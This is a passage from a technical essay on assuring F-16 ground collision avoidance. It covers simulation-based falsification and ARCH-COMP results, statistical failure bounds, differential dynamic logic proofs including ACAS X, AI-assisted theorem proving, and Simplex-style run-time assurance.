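Suppose the point-mass aircraft starts at 2,300 feet and 540 feet per second, and spends 1.5 seconds on the delay and the roll before a 5-g pull. It levels out at about 420 feet from a 63-degree dive and at about 90 feet from a 72-degree dive. Both runs pass, but the second is much closer to failing. The level-out altitude drops by about 37 feet per degree between the two runs, so an optimizer would try steeper dives, and linear extrapolation predicts a crash just past 74 degrees.

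Specifications with several conditions need a rule for combining scores. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of the two values, and if either is enough, it is the larger. This causes trouble when the units differ. For example, if the specification is "altitude stays above zero and g stays below 9", a run that clears the ground by 300 feet and peaks at 8.5 g has a robustness of 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the clearance fell to 10 feet, so the score guiding the search would not reflect that the aircraft was nearing the ground. The tool ForeSee avoids this by scoring one condition at a time and using a tree search to decide which.

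### Choosing the next run

The simplest tools pass the robustness value to a general-purpose optimizer. Simulated annealing changes the starting state a little and keeps the change if the robustness falls. It sometimes keeps a worse state, which helps it escape local minima. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried starting states and how uncertain each prediction is. It then simulates the state with the largest expected improvement.

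Other tools search a surrogate, a faster substitute for the simulator. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate, fits a simple surrogate to a few runs and searches it for failures. It then checks each failure on the original model, and if the original does not fail, it refits the surrogate and searches again. FReaK approximates the system with linear equations, computes their reachable set, and next simulates the trajectory with the lowest robustness. The reachable set doesn't need to be sound, because the real simulator checks every candidate.

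Since 2026 the search tools have included one that uses a language model. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes GLLMPro, which gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the specification, the inputs' names and limits, and the robustness of the runs so far. The model proposes up to eight new runs at a time, and ordinary code discards any that repeat earlier runs or exceed the limits.

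GLLMPro did best when the meaning of the inputs, such as "throttle" and "brake", suggested how to violate the specification. One specification for a car's automatic transmission requires the speed to stay below 120 for 20 seconds. GLLMPro violated it with its first simulation in all ten trials, while uniform random sampling never did within 1,500 simulations. A less obvious specification requires the car to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. GLLMPro needed 36 simulations on average to violate this one, and random sampling needed about 20. GLLMPro's developers submitted no result for the F-16.

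### The F-16 results of July 2026

The competition's F-16 problem uses the 16-variable ground collision avoidance model. The goal is to find a run in which the altitude reaches zero within 15 seconds. Only three starting angles vary, with roll between 36 and 51 degrees, pitch between 63 and 72 degrees below the horizon, and yaw across a 45-degree range. Over flat ground, yaw doesn't affect whether the aircraft crashes, so only roll and pitch matter. Each tool had ten trials of at most 1,500 simulations, except Part-X, which had up to 2,000.

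| Method | Trials with a crash | Mean simulations to first crash | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 10 of 10 | 147.0 | 141 |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 10 of 10 | 45.9 | 33 |
| ConBO-LS (Bayesian optimization) | 10 of 10 | 123.0 | 125 |
| ATheNA (annealing with a hand-written score) | 10 of 10 | 388.5 | 375.5 |
| Part-X (partitioning with surrogates) | 0 of 10 | none | none |

Random sampling found ten crashes in 1,470 simulations, so about 0.7 percent of the starting box leads to a crash (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.2 percent). If these runs are correct, the specification is false for this box, and no sound tool can prove it. An analyst would have to remove the failing states from the box and prove the specification for the rest.

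Every run starts in a steep dive with the recovery already under way, whereas a working trigger would have started the recovery earlier. The crashes therefore do not show that the recovery logic is badly designed. This maneuver cannot recover from the starting states that led to crashes, and some of them may be unrecoverable by any maneuver.

The results also give little evidence that guided searches beat random ones on this problem. ARIsTEO was about three times as fast as random sampling in 2026, but *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists a mean of 171.9 simulations for the same tool with the same stated settings, slightly worse than the random result. ConBO-LS uses its first 100 simulations for an initial sample, so the guided part of its search accounts for few of its simulations.

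ATheNA did worse than random sampling by more than chance can plausibly explain. Half of its score comes from a rule its developers wrote to favor steep dives and large bank angles, where the point-mass model would also predict danger. Either the crashes lie elsewhere in the box or the annealing wasted many runs. Only two variables matter, so the search should be easy if the robustness value varies smoothly. The optimizers' poor results may mean that the value changes abruptly near the crashes.

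### An upper bound of zero

Part-X searches for crashes and also estimates what fraction of the starting box fails. It divides the box into subregions, fits a Gaussian process to the robustness in each, and keeps dividing where the sign of the robustness is unclear. *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022) defines the failing fraction as the part of the box where a chosen quantile of the robustness predicted by the Gaussian processes is below zero. For the F-16, Part-X found no crash, and its 95 percent confidence bounds on the failing fraction were both zero.

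If 0.7 percent of the box fails, 2,000 random simulations should include about 14 crashes. Part-X does not sample uniformly, but missing them all in ten trials would still be extremely unlikely. A difference in set-up is a more likely explanation.

The published set-ups look the same, with identical angle ranges in the reports for 2021, 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The 2019 report gives other ranges, but *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) explains that this was a misprint. The Part-X row has not changed since 2022, so its result of zero is at least four years older than the random-sampling result beside it.

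None of these set-up descriptions gives the starting altitude or speed, and a small difference in altitude would be enough to eliminate the crashes. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to F-16 problems with different starting altitudes and found failing regions at 2,300 and 2,338. By the point-mass estimate, each degree of dive adds about 37 feet to the altitude lost, and each degree of bank adds about 6 feet at a roll rate of 90 degrees per second. If the crashes fill 0.7 percent of the box, in the corner with the steepest dive and bank, starting about 20 feet higher would eliminate all of them.

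Earlier results also suggest that the F-16 model or its fixed starting values probably changed after 2022, or differ between the versions that the teams run. *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) includes a tool that chose its F-16 starting states uniformly at random. It found no crash in 50 trials of 300 simulations, where the 2026 rate would predict about 100 crashes. The only F-16 entry in the main comparison of 2022 shows no crash either. In 2023, one tool crashed the aircraft in all ten trials and another in seven (Menghi et al., 2023, *ARCH-COMP 2023*). Improvements in search tools can't explain why the 2019 tool found no crash, because uniform random sampling doesn't improve from year to year.

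Nobody has independently confirmed the F-16 crashes, because the competition's validation software does not support that model. The *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024) listed support as planned work, and it was still only planned in 2026. On other problems, validation has caught configuration errors and mismatched versions of the simulated model, either of which could explain the disagreement here. Rerunning one reported crash in the version of the F-16 model that Part-X used would probably settle it.

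Even with identical set-ups, the bound of zero would deserve little trust, because in the same results Part-X also gave zero as the upper bound on the failing fraction for a specification it had found violations of. That transmission specification requires the car to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X found violations in all ten trials, after 66.5 simulations on average. Uniform random sampling found them after 74 simulations on average, which implies a failing fraction of more than 1 percent.

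The contradiction is possible because the bound applies to the surrogate. If the Gaussian process smooths over a small failing region, the estimated failure volume is exactly zero, even if the search has found real failures. Counting failures in random runs could never give a bound of zero. After 2,000 runs without a failure, an analyst could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that less than 0.15 percent of the box fails.

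### What clean runs can guarantee

That last figure comes from the rule of three. If a random run fails with probability p, then N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After N clean runs, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. The rule requires no knowledge of the aircraft and works the same with 2 variables or 16.

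Calculating an upper bound on the crash probability from the number of crash-free runs requires the runs to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Runs chosen by an optimizer don't meet this requirement, because each depends on the results of earlier runs. A directed search that finds no crashes in 1,500 runs may be more reassuring than 1,500 random runs without a crash, but it doesn't support such a bound.

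Conformal prediction uses the same kind of sampling to bound a quantity instead of a failure rate. Suppose an engineer simulates 99 random recoveries and records the lowest altitude in each. A hundredth recovery from the same distribution is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of going lower than all the others. If the lowest of the 99 was 210 feet, the next recovery will stay at or above 210 feet with at least 99 percent probability. The argument holds for any distribution.

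The method can also put error margins on predictions made in flight. In 2023 Lars Lindemann and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 flights. A neural network predicts the rest of a flight from its beginning, and its errors are measured on a separate set of runs. Suppose the 990th smallest error in 999 such runs is 60 feet. If the network predicts a lowest altitude of 300 feet for a new flight, the aircraft will stay above 240 feet with 99 percent probability.

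This probability is an average over all flights, so if 1 percent of dives begin with the aircraft inverted, the guarantee can hold even if the prediction is wrong for every inverted dive.

Both methods also depend on the assumed distribution of starting states. The competition's 0.7 percent is the failure rate for angles drawn evenly from a box, and nobody claims that emergencies occur that way. Suppose all the crashes come from the steepest of the nine degrees of pitch. The crash rate would then be about 6 percent if real emergencies always began in that degree, and zero if they never did. Engineers have a few dozen documented saves for estimating the real distribution, and these leave out emergencies that ended in an undocumented crash.

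### A failure rate of one in a billion

The usual benchmark for catastrophic failures of civil aircraft is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a recovery fails less than once in 10⁹ attempts takes about 3×10⁹ independent recoveries without a failure. These would take about 1,400 years to fly one after another at 15 seconds each. If one crashed, engineers would have to repair the software and start again, or accept a higher failure rate.

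In 1993, the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli turned this arithmetic into a general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered the obvious ways to avoid the long test. Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix faults, but reaching such low rates with any confidence still takes an impractical amount of testing. They can also run several independently written programs and use the majority output. If two versions each failed once in 30,000 runs, and their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion runs. But experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and proving independence at this level would take as much testing as the original problem.

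Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian reasoning. An observer with no prior knowledge who watches a system run for t hours without failure should give it only about even odds of surviving another t hours. Strong prior evidence improves the odds, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence rather than the test.

A recovery system has to recover the aircraft only when a pilot is about to crash, which reduces the testing needed to show that it does so reliably. If that happened once in 100,000 flight hours, a recovery that failed once in 10,000 attempts would contribute 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, and 30,000 runs without a failure would be enough to show this. That is a reduction by a factor of 100,000, but it applies only to failures to recover. The software could also take control wrongly at any moment of any flight, and showing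 by flying that this causes fewer than 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour would take 3×10⁹ flight hours, or about 340,000 years.

Simulation is another answer, because simulated recoveries can run faster than real time and in parallel. If each takes a tenth of a second on a processor core, 3×10⁹ of them take about nine and a half core-years, or three and a half days on a thousand cores. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore does not rule out measuring a very low failure rate in a model that runs as fast as the F-16 benchmark. But the measured rate would be the model's, and it would depend on the distribution of starting states that the engineer chose. An error in the wind-tunnel data or a bug in the simulator would affect all three billion runs.

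Rare-event sampling needs far fewer runs. One version, called splitting, uses the robustness value to break a tiny probability into a product of moderate ones. The engineer simulates 1,000 random recoveries, keeps the 100 that came closest to the ground, and generates 1,000 new ones that come at least as close. Each round reaches events ten times rarer, so nine rounds, or 9,000 simulations, reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. Under ideal conditions the estimate is accurate to within about 30 percent. Dawson and Fan's work on a simulated F-16 takes a related approach, sampling many different failures instead of searching for the single worst one.

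Under ideal conditions, the robustness value falls gradually on the way to every kind of failure. Suppose instead that the software rolls the aircraft the long way round from one narrow band of bank angles, and the aircraft hits the ground. Recoveries from just outside the band might clear the ground by 500 feet, so the sampler would discard them and move toward other kinds of failure. Its estimate of the failure probability would then be far too low, and nothing would indicate a problem. When the probability is this small, the estimate also depends on the extreme tails of the assumed distribution of emergencies, where there are no data.

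Another reply is that each run provides more information than a pass or fail. The rule of three treats the aircraft as a black box, but engineers know that dives from similar starting conditions usually end at similar altitudes. In the competition's F-16 problem, only roll and pitch matter, so a grid with 0.1-degree spacing needs about 13,700 simulations. Every other start is within 0.05 degrees of a grid point in each angle, and the point-mass estimate puts its lowest altitude less than 3 feet from that grid point's.

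If every run on the grid cleared the ground by more than that, the whole box would be safe, with no probabilities involved. This conclusion depends on a proven limit to how fast the lowest altitude can change between neighboring starts. The limit has to come from the equations, because simulation could miss a mode switch or table edge in the full model that breaks it between two grid points.

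## Proofs about simplified maneuvers, and the gap between model and aircraft

Deductive verification proves the safety claim from the equations of motion, without simulating runs or computing sets of states. A single short proof can cover every speed and dive angle over any length of time. Researchers have produced such proofs for point-mass aircraft, though not for the full F-16 model. They have used one of these proofs to check a real collision avoidance system.

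### Proving a pull-up safe

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal language for claims about hybrid systems. It describes the system as a program whose steps can be assignments, choices, loops and differential equations. In dL, [α]φ means that every state the program α can reach satisfies the condition φ. The claim for a recovery has the form

altitude ≥ height needed → [pull up] altitude ≥ 0

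The theorem prover KeYmaera, and later its successor KeYmaera X, checks proofs of such formulas with a computer.

The usual proof relies on an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. The prover has to establish that every starting state is in the set, that the system cannot leave it, and that every state in it is safe. The second condition can be checked without solving the differential equations, because the check depends only on the direction in which the state moves.

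For the point-mass pull-up, let h be the altitude, γ the dive angle, V the speed and n the lift as a multiple of weight. A suitable invariant is F ≥ 0, where

F = h − V²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1))

F is the altitude left over after subtracting the constant-radius estimate of the height lost. From the equations of motion, its rate of change is

dF/dt = V·sin γ·(1 − cos γ) / (n − 1)

This is never negative during a dive, so F cannot fall below zero if it starts at zero or above. The subtracted term is never negative either, so the aircraft is above the ground whenever F ≥ 0.

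The flowpipe for the same maneuver needed about fifty steps to cover a four-degree range of dive angles at one speed. This argument covers all speeds, all dive angles and all values of n above 1. It also remains valid if the aircraft pulls harder than n or flies slower than V, so n only has to be a lower bound on the pull and V an upper bound on the speed.

The proof's invariant requires more altitude than the pull-up uses. In the benchmark's 72-degree dive, it requires about 1,570 feet, while the exact point-mass loss is 1,440. The exact formula contains a logarithm, whereas KeYmaera reduces its proofs to polynomial inequalities, which an algorithm can always decide in principle. Wider bounds increase the excess. If the aircraft fell 3,600 feet with thrust canceling drag, it would reach 723 feet per second. Using that speed as V raises the required altitude to about 2,810 feet, although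 the pull-up itself would lose about 1,700.

The hard part is finding an invariant. For the full F-16 model, it would have to be an inequality in up to 16 variables that holds across every edge in the aerodynamic tables.

### Roundabouts in the air

Most published aircraft proofs in dL concern collisions between aircraft. Platzer and Clarke's 2009 paper *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* proved the safety of a roundabout maneuver, in which aircraft on conflicting paths circle a common point. Earlier proofs had mostly assumed straight paths with instant turns, which no aircraft can make. An automated search had also found collisions in the classical roundabout maneuver when the aircraft did not approach at right angles.

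In the new maneuver, the aircraft agree on a center and a radius. Each turns right through a 60-degree arc until it meets the circle at a tangent, circles to the left, and leaves in its original direction. Platzer and Clarke verified each phase separately and showed that each one ends in a state from which the next is safe. For the circling phase, with a simplified instant entry, proving that the aircraft stay separated took 10 seconds of computation for two aircraft and 31 minutes for five, where the proof has to cover ten pairs.

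The maneuver can start only if each aircraft is √3·r from the center and heading toward it, and the two are at least √2·(p + 2πr/3) apart, where p is the separation to protect. If p is 5 miles, two aircraft that meet head-on can satisfy both conditions only if the radius r is at least 14 miles, so they have to agree on the maneuver when they are about 49 miles apart. Aircraft that cross at right angles can never satisfy both. Much of the required distance comes from the proof's over-approximation of the entry, which allows each aircraft to fly in any direction for as long as the entry takes.

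A dL program stops when a required condition fails, and a stopped run cannot violate the safety claim. The theorem is therefore true, but it does not show that aircraft crossing at right angles are safe. Anyone relying on such a proof has to check which encounters it covers as well as whether it is correct.

*Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers* (Loos, Renshaw and Platzer, 2013) removed the limit on the number of aircraft. In one of its two designs, each aircraft has a disc around it with twice the radius of its tightest turn. When two discs come within the minimum separation of each other, both discs stop moving and each aircraft circles inside its own. The proof only needs to show that any two discs stay apart and that any aircraft can stay inside its disc, so it holds for any number of aircraft. Aircraft can also start circling at different times, which the roundabout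 proof did not allow. At 450 knots and a maximum turn rate of 1.5 degrees per second, the disc would have a radius of about 9.5 nautical miles, so the method needs a lot of empty airspace.

### Checking the advice of ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's planned successor to the collision warning system on today's airliners. It tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, and it chooses this advice from a large table of scores. A computer optimized the scores to prevent near collisions (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) while alerting pilots as little as possible.

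The table is too large to include in a dL proof. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) instead gives each piece of advice a safe region, the positions and speeds from which following that advice prevents a near collision. It proves in KeYmaera that the regions are correct, then compares them with the table.

Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, and one pilot immediately follows the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating upward at g/4, the aircraft reaches that climb rate in 3.1 seconds and gains 100 feet in 5.6 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft are more than about 4,900 feet apart. The proof allows the pilot to climb faster than advised, so the region includes only positions that are also safe at faster climb rates.

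The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 combinations of values stored in the table. With an assumed pilot response time of three seconds, 2.3 percent were counterexamples, in which the system's advice was outside its safe region although some other advice would have been provably safe. The remaining 97.7 percent is not a safety rate, because it includes states from which no available advice is provably safe.

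In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs at 3,000 feet per minute toward another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass after 22 seconds. Without advice, the first aircraft would be about 1,000 feet above the second by then. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot complies, the first aircraft levels off 155 feet above its starting altitude. The second has descended to 89 feet above that altitude when they pass, so they are 66 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would pass, and the developers began to correct it.

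Most of the counterexamples were less serious, because the proof assumed that the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X updates its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore also gives formally proved regions where the first advice is acceptable if later advice can still correct it. With these regions, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration.

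The ACAS X team had independently found the "do not climb" error through simulation, but the proof made it possible to check billions of states without simulating them, because each check only evaluates a formula. The check covers only the table's stored points, and in flight the system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues show that a piece of advice can score highest in the middle of a cell even if it doesn't score highest at any of the corners.

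These proofs also assume that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) lets the other aircraft maneuver, which turns the problem into a game. It proves that from certain states the first aircraft always has a maneuver that avoids a near collision, whatever the other does within its limits. The two aircraft's vertical acceleration limits have to differ, because if the other aircraft can accelerate just as hard as the first, it can cancel every attempt to gain separation.

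The models share several simplifications. All of them treat positions and speeds as exactly known, and none includes wind.

| Proof | Motion | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Point-mass pull-up | vertical plane, speed at most V | at least n times the weight in lift from the first instant |
| Roundabout | horizontal plane, equal constant speeds, instant changes of turn rate | all aircraft agree on the circle and change phase at the same moment |
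| Discs | horizontal plane, constant speed, instant changes of turn rate | every aircraft uses the controller, and the discs fit in the airspace |
| ACAS X safe regions | straight paths seen from above, with one aircraft changing its climb rate | one other aircraft at constant velocity, and a pilot who responds within 5 seconds at g/4 or more |
| ACAS X game | both aircraft can change their climb rates; in one version the other can also turn | the other aircraft's vertical acceleration is limited |

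### From the model to the aircraft

Even if all these theorems are correct, the maneuvers may still be unsafe in real aircraft, which take time to roll and build up g, fly in moving air, and measure their positions with errors. These differences matter more for a late recovery from a dive than for the roundabout, which starts with miles of margin.

Treating quantities such as lift, reaction time and separation as symbols in a dL proof answers part of the objection, because the proof then holds for every value that satisfies the stated conditions. Jeannin and colleagues could therefore repeat their comparison with 16 combinations of delay and acceleration without a new proof. Similarly, an analyst who can count on only 3 g from the wing can set n to 3 in the pull-up invariant. In the 72-degree dive, this doubles the required altitude to about 3,130 feet, which would cause many nuisance activations.

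A proof can treat wind as a worst-case disturbance, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues point out that if such disturbances were unlimited, it would be impossible to prove even that an aircraft can take off. The analyst has to exclude unlikely events, and choosing the limits takes judgment. Ghorbal and colleagues propose bounding the total probability of everything excluded, so that the proof applies with at least a known probability.

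Sensor errors are harder to handle this way. Navigation software averages out noise by combining many measurements, assuming the errors are mostly unrelated. An adversary that controls the errors could make them all point in the same direction, which real sensors would almost never do. The proof must either ignore the benefit of averaging or restrict which sequences of errors can occur. Ghorbal and colleagues describe the second option as an open problem.

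**Conformance testing** checks the model against the aircraft. Engineers fly a maneuver, give the model the same starting state and commands, and measure how much the two differ. If the aircraft builds up g 0.3 seconds later than the model, they can add that delay to the model and prove the claim again. At the dive's descent rate of 514 feet per second, the aircraft descends about 150 feet during the delay. Each flight tests the model only under the conditions flown.

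The form of a proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. The pull-up proof assumes only that the lift is at least n, the speed is at most V and the air is not sinking, so the model does not have to match the aircraft in all 16 variables. Engineers can concentrate on testing the conditions most likely to violate these assumptions, such as a heavy weapons load at low speed. If the proof used the full aerodynamic model, they would have to test many more quantities.

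Monitors check the proof's assumptions during flight. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, derives these checks from the verified model, so a violation means the proof no longer applies. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a similar check for ACAS X that would compare each piece of advice with its safe region and replace the advice if necessary.

The flight computer could calculate F continuously during the pull-up. In the model F never falls, so a falling value would mean that an assumption had failed, because of a downdraft, weak lift or excess speed, for example. If the wing delivered 4 g instead of 5 in the 72-degree dive, F would start to fall by about 40 feet per second. An aircraft that began its recovery with F at exactly zero would get this warning too late, because at 4 g it would need about 310 feet more than it had. A monitor can help only if enough altitude remains for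 another response, and it depends on the same sensors as the controller.

A monitor can also be too strict. Ghorbal and colleagues proved the soundness of a monitor for aircraft that avoid each other by turning. For two aircraft in straight flight, it compares a constant of their relative motion with (v₁ + v₂)·p, where v₁ and v₂ are their speeds. If the aircraft fly side by side in the same direction at the same speed, that constant is zero, so the monitor can't establish that they are safe even if they are 50 miles apart. A usable system would need a more precise test for such cases.

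### Proofs written by AI

Each of these proofs took experts considerable work, and AI has begun to reduce that work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned existing tests into exact specifications and wrote the proofs, and that a separate program, Rocq, checked them. The proofs cover 239 entry points, in single-threaded programs for one type of processor running in a modeled version of Linux.

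AI models have written proofs about hybrid systems, but it is unclear whether such proofs have been used for flight-control software, much of which is not public. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model proposes a sequence of proof steps, KeYmaera X checks each one, and the model summarizes what went wrong before it tries again. A mistake by the model can therefore waste time but cannot produce a false theorem.

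The method proved all five test problems, none of which KeYmaera X could solve with its own automation. Each proof took at most eight attempts and $24 of model use. One problem, a cooling system for a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days. The others were a train with air brakes, a chemical reaction, an oscillator, and a population of predators and prey. Reachability tools had followed a similar predator-prey model for 3.64 time units in their annual competition, whereas this proof covers unlimited time.

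None of the five problems involves an aircraft, and all are far smaller than the F-16 model. By late 2026 GPT-5 was no longer among the strongest models, so newer ones could probably do more. Finding an invariant for a simplified recovery that includes the delay and the roll looks like a reasonable next problem for this method.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the effort goes into stating the right claim. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specifications, models and assumptions are now the bottleneck. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that someone has to define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. For ground collision avoidance, that definition includes what counts as a nuisance activation.

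A proof about code also differs from a proof about motion. The claims in the Anthropic project are about what a program does inside a computer, such as whether it can crash on some input. If a programmer reversed the sign of the pitch-rate term in the F-16 benchmark's elevator rule, a proof that the program never crashes would still hold, but the elevator would amplify the pitching motion that the term should damp.

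A proof in dL, by contrast, covers the motion but treats the controller as exact mathematics, while a flight computer rounds its numbers and acts at fixed intervals. A code proof could show that the program's output stays within a stated tolerance of the intended control law, and the proof about motion could then include that tolerance as a disturbance. AI could help write both proofs, but the bounds on the wing's lift would still have to come from wind-tunnel and flight tests.

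## Run-time assurance with a backup maneuver

Run-time assurance uses an onboard monitor that only has to deal with the aircraft's current state, which it can measure, whereas a proof made before flight has to cover every state in which a recovery might begin. Before a safe recovery becomes impossible, the monitor hands control to a trusted backup maneuver or blends that maneuver into the commands.

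Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe run-time assurance as a filter between a controller and the machine it controls. The filter takes the machine's state and the controller's command, and outputs a safe command that differs as little as possible from the original.

### The Simplex argument

The simplest version is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performing but unverified controller, a trusted backup, a monitor, and a rule for switching between the controllers. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which Crenshaw (2008) summarizes as switching between a high-performance and a high-assurance controller. The Boeing 777's flight software has a similar structure, with a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one.

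The safety argument has three premises:

- There is a known set of safe states that the aircraft never leaves while the backup is flying it.
- The monitor detects that the aircraft is about to leave this set while it is still inside.
- The switch then gives the backup control, and the aircraft responds as the model predicts.

If all three premises hold and the aircraft starts inside the set, it stays there whatever the untrusted controller commands. None of the premises depends on how that controller works, so engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

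The known set has to be smaller than the set of states that look safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but would need about 330 feet to stop at 1 g. For an aircraft, the set can contain only recoverable states, and the backup also has to end somewhere safe. A fighter can't stop as a car can, and a pull-up ends in a climb, in which the aircraft eventually loses too much speed or meets a higher mountain. Designers of other fixed-wing systems have used a circle that the aircraft can fly until its fuel runs out.

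Whether the monitor detects the edge in time depends partly on how often it runs. At each check, it has to test the state that the aircraft will reach by the next check. In the benchmark's 72-degree dive, with three seconds for the delay, the roll and the build-up of g, the point-mass aircraft can recover from about 2,990 feet or higher. It descends 51 feet every tenth of a second. If the monitor runs ten times a second and tests only the current state, it does nothing at 3,030 feet, because the recovery would still work. At the next check the aircraft is at 2,979 feet, too low to recover. If the monitor tests the next state, it starts the recovery at 3,030 feet, with 40 feet to spare.

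The switch can fail because of hardware, as it did when the F-16 at Osan lost electrical power. Even when the switch works, the two controllers may alternate many times a second if the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is back inside the set, because an untrusted controller that is still heading for the edge will trigger the switch again at once. Hobbs and colleagues call a design latched if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

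Run-time assurance also adds components that can fail and that engineers must verify. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. In other cases, it lets engineers verify a monitor and a backup instead, which are usually simpler than the main controller. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, is based on this reasoning.

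### The pilot as the untrusted controller

The F-16's Auto GCAS fits this description, with a human being in the untrusted role.

| Part of Simplex | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | the pilot |
| Trusted backup | a roll to wings level and a 5-g pull-up |
| Monitor | software that predicts the recovery and compares it with the terrain map |
| Switching rule | take control when the predicted recovery reaches the buffer, and return it once the aircraft will clear the terrain |

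The Simplex argument requires that the untrusted controller cannot overrule the switch, but Auto GCAS lets the pilot interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Its designers also disabled it in some conditions. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that it not activate during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed or an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it needs has failed. The guarantee therefore does not hold for every pilot command or in every state.

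These exceptions follow from the rule "first do no harm". Simplex assumes that the backup is correct and the main controller may be wrong, but in a fighter the main controller is the pilot, who is usually right.

### Simulating the backup instead of storing the set

The monitor must determine whether a state is in the known set. One option is to compute the set before the flight and store it, which Hobbs and colleagues call an explicit approach. For the full F-16 model over flat ground, this would require storing the lowest safe altitude for every combination of 12 other variables. With fifty values per variable, that is about 2×10²⁰ numbers.

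The implicit approach never computes the whole set. The monitor simulates the backup from the current state and checks the result. In symbols, the implicit safe set is

S = { x : h(φ(θ, x)) ≥ 0 for every θ from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in C }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state after the backup has flown for θ seconds from state x, and h is the margin of safety, such as height above the terrain buffer. The backup set C is a small set of safe states that the backup never leaves, such as states close to steady level flight.

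The set S is invariant under the backup. If x is in S and the backup flies for one second, the simulated trajectory from the new state is the old one with its first second removed and another second added at the end. The part kept from the old trajectory is safe, and the added second lies in C because the backup never leaves C, so the new state is also in S.

In the benchmark's recovery, the pull can stop when the nose reaches the horizon, even though the aircraft is still descending at about 16 degrees. A monitor that ended its simulation at that moment could accept a state from which the aircraft hits the ground a few seconds later.

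A simulation can also account for conditions that a stored set would have to include in advance. It can look up the terrain along the predicted path, and if the aircraft has dropped its bombs, engineers need only change the weight in the model. Engineers also only have to show beforehand that the real recovery differs from the simulated one by no more than the buffer allows, rather than prove that the recovery succeeds from every state. Flight tests can measure that difference.

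**Computing time** for simulating a recovery depends on the aircraft model. On a laptop, a Python simulation of the 16-variable F-16 ran about 55 times faster than real time, so a 15-second recovery takes 0.27 seconds to simulate. In that time, an aircraft in the benchmark's dive falls 140 feet. Compiled code would be much faster, but comparing several escape paths multiplies the work. Altunkaya and Özkol argue that the computing load has typically limited prediction-based designs to point-mass models.

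**Model accuracy** is a more serious limitation. The monitor restarts its simulation from fresh measurements each time, so errors do not build up before the trigger. Once the recovery begins, there is no second backup, and any difference between the model and the aircraft uses up part of the buffer. Longer predictions are also less accurate. A larger backup set would allow shorter predictions but is harder to find. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) addresses how to enlarge the set during operation.

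To allow for gusts or uncertain lift, the monitor would have to compute a reachable set in flight instead of a single trajectory. One method that Hobbs and colleagues describe runs one simulation with twice as many variables, or 32 for the F-16, to compute a box that contains the reachable set. The method requires a special decomposition of the equations, and a box much larger than the set would make the recovery start earlier than necessary.

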